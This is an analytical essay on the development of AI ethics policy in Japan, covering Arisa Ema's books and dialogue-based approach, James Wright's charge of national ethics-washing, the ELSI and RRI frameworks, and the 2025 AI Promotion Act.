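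In her 2022 lecture Ema still counted autonomous weapons as "technology yet to be seen", though Gal had told the JSAI meeting five years earlier that they already existed. Gal had also asked the researchers whether they should develop such technology even if they could. One panellist replied that nobody can tell in advance which uses are good, so researchers should imagine the effects as far as they can.

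Ema's lecture described the difficulty as the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people struggle to predict a technology's effects before it is in use and to control it once it has spread. This is a reason to discuss machines that don't exist yet, even though much of what people say about them will be wrong.

Some of that technology has since arrived. By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is a limited kind of autonomy. Their success doesn't show that they have a self or are conscious.

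## How the book was received and whether dialogue is enough

No signed review of *A Traveler's Guide to the AI Society* in a Japanese newspaper or academic journal has turned up, nor has a translation or a course that uses it. Scholars of Japanese AI policy do cite Ema, but not necessarily this book. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, for example, cites a conference talk, a blog post and an essay she co-wrote. Ema mentioned the book in one sentence of her February 2020 interview with APF Canada.

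Ema returns to parts of it in two later books. The first is an illustrated guide, *Illustrations and diagrams AI To Shakai* (2021), which she summarises on a University of Tokyo page. It has another column on the task-separation workshop, and again treats a vision of AI as a choice about what kind of society to live in. Ema adds that these choices involve trade-offs. A society that saves energy efficiently may also steer people's behaviour, and one where people easily find others who share their interests may rarely show them other values. A Taiwanese publisher brought out this guide, not the 2019 book, in 2022.

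The second book, *Bunshin robot to no Tsukiaikata* ("How to 'Get along with' Avatar Robots?"; Ema, 2024), is for younger readers. Ema writes about people who can't easily leave their homes or hospitals and who work, for instance as café staff, by remotely operating a robot called OriHime. One of these "pilots", who is bedridden, told her what a joy it was to "walk and work by myself". Ema concluded that isolation from society is harder to bear than the physical limits themselves, and that able-bodied people easily miss this. She also warns that remote work shouldn't become a reason to overwork people. While the 2019 book is about connecting groups that already talk about AI, here she asks whose perspectives matter and gives much of the space to people whom others usually speak for.

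### The charge of ethics-washing

James Wright, an anthropologist who also works in STS, indirectly criticises Ema's case for dialogue. In *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, he judges the country's AI principles as a whole and does not review her book, but she sat on several of the committees he criticises. He read official reports and policy documents from 2014 to 2023, and in 2021 he interviewed three members of the committees that drafted the principles, for about an hour each.

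Wright accuses Japan of "ethics-washing" on a national scale, which means publishing ethical principles to look responsible or to delay regulation, without changing practice. He argues that the principles had little concrete detail and that nobody had the means to enforce them. In its 2017 draft, the communications ministry's conference wrote that it was "NOT appropriate" (capitals in the original) to treat its guidelines as a step towards regulation.

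Wright starts with JSAI, which set up its ethics committee after the row over the maid cover. Its 2017 guidelines still don't mention sexism. He thinks the committee, in wanting to reassure the public, assumed that people had misunderstood AI researchers, when the critics had understood the cover well. JSAI's members did acknowledge in the fourth article that AI may create discrimination. But people chose the drawing without using AI, so a warning about AI's effects would hardly have stopped them.

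Wright next criticizes the government's picture of the future. Since 2016 its science plans have aimed at "Society 5.0", a "super smart society" that is supposed to follow the information society. The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI call for an "AI-Ready Society", one that has adapted to the use of AI. Wright thinks this gets the order wrong, because people are to change so that the technology can succeed. In his view it also moves the risks and the promised equality into a future that nobody can inspect, while discrimination continues in today's AI industry. Ema had made a similar objection in 2016 to surveys that ignored society's influence on technology. The Social Principles, which her own council published three years later, are open to the same objection.

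Wright also argues that officials cared less about the content of the principles than about Japan being seen to lead, above all by voters at home. One interviewee traced the phrase "AI network society" to a "political struggle between three ministries" over who should own AI, because the communications ministry could claim the subject if AI was a matter of networks. Another interviewee thought the phrase expressed a Japanese way of seeing people and machines as interdependent. Both explanations may be right, and three interviews are too few to tell.

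### What the drafters gave up to agree

One member of the Cabinet Office council says in the paper that the group debated a "uniquely Japanese" principle in line with Article Nine of the constitution, by which Japan renounces war. It would have prohibited the military development or use of AI, for example in autonomous weapons. The other members mostly hesitated. The interviewee sympathised and told Wright that it was "really scary to write that kind of thing in an official Japanese document". The council dropped the idea so that the principles could win agreement abroad, particularly in the United States and China.

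Something similar happened at the communications ministry. Some computer scientists there argued that people would not be able to control AI in the future, and legal scholars answered that people must control it. A member who helped with the drafting said that the group chose an abstract, soft-law approach so that experts from various fields could agree.

This is a fair description of what soft law is good for. People who disagree about the future of AI could at least sign the same text, and do it within a year or two. The ministry's conference also wanted guidelines that it could review and revise as AI developed, and separate discussions for separate fields. Separate discussions are sensible, since a hospital's X-ray program and a hotel's cleaning robot go wrong in different ways. A binding law would not obviously have done better on weapons, because members who were afraid to put a ban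 into voluntary principles would probably have been more afraid to put it into a statute.

But the agreement left the underlying disagreement unresolved. "Controllability" is one of the nine principles in the 2017 draft. A developer who reads it learns that AI should be controllable, but not what to do if the computer scientists were right. Dialogue of the kind Ema recommends is supposed to bring such differences into the open, and in the meetings it evidently did. The published text omits them, although an outsider might have found them useful.

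All three interviewees told Wright that Japan's documents had helped set the international agenda and, in particular, had influenced the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The dates are consistent with this claim, since the Social Principles came out in March 2019 and the OECD adopted its own in May. In June the G20 endorsed principles modelled on the OECD's, and more than 50 governments, including those of the United States and China, have since agreed to them.

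The claim is hard to check, though, because it comes from people who helped to write the Japanese texts. Two of them also said they had compared and combined existing principles, including those of the IEEE and the Future of Life Institute, so any resemblance between the OECD's text and Japan's may come from those earlier documents. Even if Japan did influence the OECD, it influenced another set of principles, which doesn't show whether Japanese companies build their software differently.

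### Ema's own criticisms

Some of Wright's best evidence comes from Ema. In 2019 she reported that women made up 13.8% of the council that wrote the Social Principles, of which she was a member, compared with 43.1% of the group behind the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. She repeated the figure to APF Canada. One aim of the principles is a society in which gender is no barrier, which is why Wright calls the figure a stark illustration of ethics-washing. He adds that the ministry's conference was about 95% men.

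The figures show that the council didn't meet its own standard in the choice of members, the one matter entirely under the government's control, but not what a more balanced council would have written. Ema attributed such biases to Japanese society rather than to AI in particular, and pointed out that Japan ranked last among the G7 countries in the Global Gender Gap Report 2020. She also told APF Canada that public interest in AI in Japan centred on economic innovation and that attention to inclusion and sustainability was still weak, although both belong to the "Basic Philosophy" of the Social Principles.

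Her other criticism is of ELSI ("ethical, legal and social implications", or "issues"), the method behind most of these documents. It dates from 1990, when the American part of the Human Genome Project began to fund research into the consequences of genetics alongside the genetics itself. Japan's government adopted it in the 2000s. In a 2021 essay, Ema and three colleagues objected that officials there had come to treat ethical and social questions as problems to clear away so that society could enjoy the benefits of research. Officials gave that job to scholars of the humanities and social sciences, and scientists could then feel that such questions were somebody else's business.

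The essay appeared when a revised science law was about to bring the humanities and social sciences into the government's research policy for the first time, with funding. Ema and her co-authors feared that STS scholars would become "contributors", who help put a finished technology into use, rather than "collaborators", who can affect what gets built. In the hospital's X-ray program, a contributor might draft the consent form, while a collaborator would be involved before anyone collected the images and could ask whether they included enough older women.

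They were not very hopeful. Japanese STS had grown quickly in the 2000s with government money for science communication, but by their account it had not changed the official belief that people will accept a technology once it is explained to them. Wright builds on this essay when he accuses the government of using social scientists to make AI easier to introduce. So he and Ema largely agree that ELSI is weak. Ema still kept working from the inside, and she lists a seat on the government's AI Strategy Council, which was launched in May 2023.

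The usual alternative is responsible research and innovation (RRI), which brings many kinds of people into decisions about a technology early in its development. Osaka University's *What is ELSI?* describes RRI as a broader concept that grew out of the European version of ELSI, and notes that in Japan ELSI work has often been done by an external committee. The European Commission has used RRI in its research programmes since about 2010. Ema has also taken up RRI, which suits the work she had been doing since she co-founded AIR. In July 2024 she took part in a University of Tokyo programme that covered both ELSI and RRI.

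Changing the name from ELSI (ethical, legal and social issues) to RRI (responsible research and innovation) guarantees little, because an RRI workshop held after the engineers have fixed the design is no different from ELSI. Funding requirements may matter more. Mikami (2024), in *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues of Science and Technology*, reports a growing trend towards requiring research projects to consider ELSI, and gives as an example the Moonshot programme, a large government scheme for ambitious technology. A funder can refuse to pay for a project that ignores a requirement, while a voluntary guideline carries no such penalty. Scientists may still treat the requirement as just a form to fill in.

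### Whether principles change what developers do

Most of this dispute depends on whether voluntary principles change how developers act. If they do, vague wording and a dropped clause may be an acceptable compromise to get everyone to agree. Otherwise, the committees produced little beyond agreement. Neither side has really tested this. Wright studied documents and the people who drafted them, but did not follow any company to see what it did with the principles. The drafters pointed to other international bodies.

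The first months were not encouraging. In August 2019, about half a year after the Social Principles, which include privacy, a scandal broke over a recruitment company that had sold data about its users, including students, to client firms. In November, a project associate professor at the University of Tokyo who also ran an AI company tweeted racist opinions about its hiring policy, then claimed that machine learning had produced them. Ema told APF Canada that three academic groups in machine learning responded in December with a joint statement. They declared that machine learning is only a tool to assist human decisions and promised to work on fairness. This rejected the excuse that the program was responsible, but the statement was one more voluntary text. Two scandals are little evidence of how most firms behaved, and nobody knows how many bad products the principles have prevented.

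Ema's slides of February 2025 offer some better evidence about what makes developers change course, in the form of three cases. A program that learned from comments on social media began to make discriminatory remarks, and its operators froze it. Face recognition worked less well on darker-skinned women, which led to limits on its use by the police and other public bodies. A hiring system marked applicants down for words associated with women, and its developers abandoned it. In each case, somebody acted after the bias was discovered. The cases therefore support audits, accident investigations and protection for whistleblowers, all of which Ema had recommended in 2022, because these reveal faults sooner. They give weaker support to principles, which are meant to make developers look for faults before anyone is hurt.

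The same slides give a reason to doubt that developers could solve the problem alone, however willing they were. Ema explained that because machine learning is based on statistics, it assumes that the future will be like the past, including its prejudices. In her 2022 lecture, she had titled a slide "AI's problems are society's problems". If she is right, a developer who follows every principle still starts with unequal data, and other people have to decide what should change. Her February 2026 proposal for AI literacy in schools would extend dialogue well beyond experts, but it will be years before today's pupils sit on committees or buy software for hospitals.

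Japan's parliament enacted the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. The act set up a headquarters for AI policy under the prime minister and required the government to draw up a basic plan, which the Cabinet adopted in December 2025. Companies that use AI have a duty to cooperate with government measures. Officials can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give the companies concerned guidance and advice.

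The act contains no fines, so it is closer to the soft law of 2017 than the word "law" suggests, and Wright's complaint about enforcement still applies. But the government now has a legal basis for asking a company what happened, which no committee had when it published its principles. If the answers become public, they could provide the evidence about developers' conduct that both sides have lacked. A company that ignores the advice faces no penalty under the act, though it may still be breaking existing laws on privacy, copyright or product safety.
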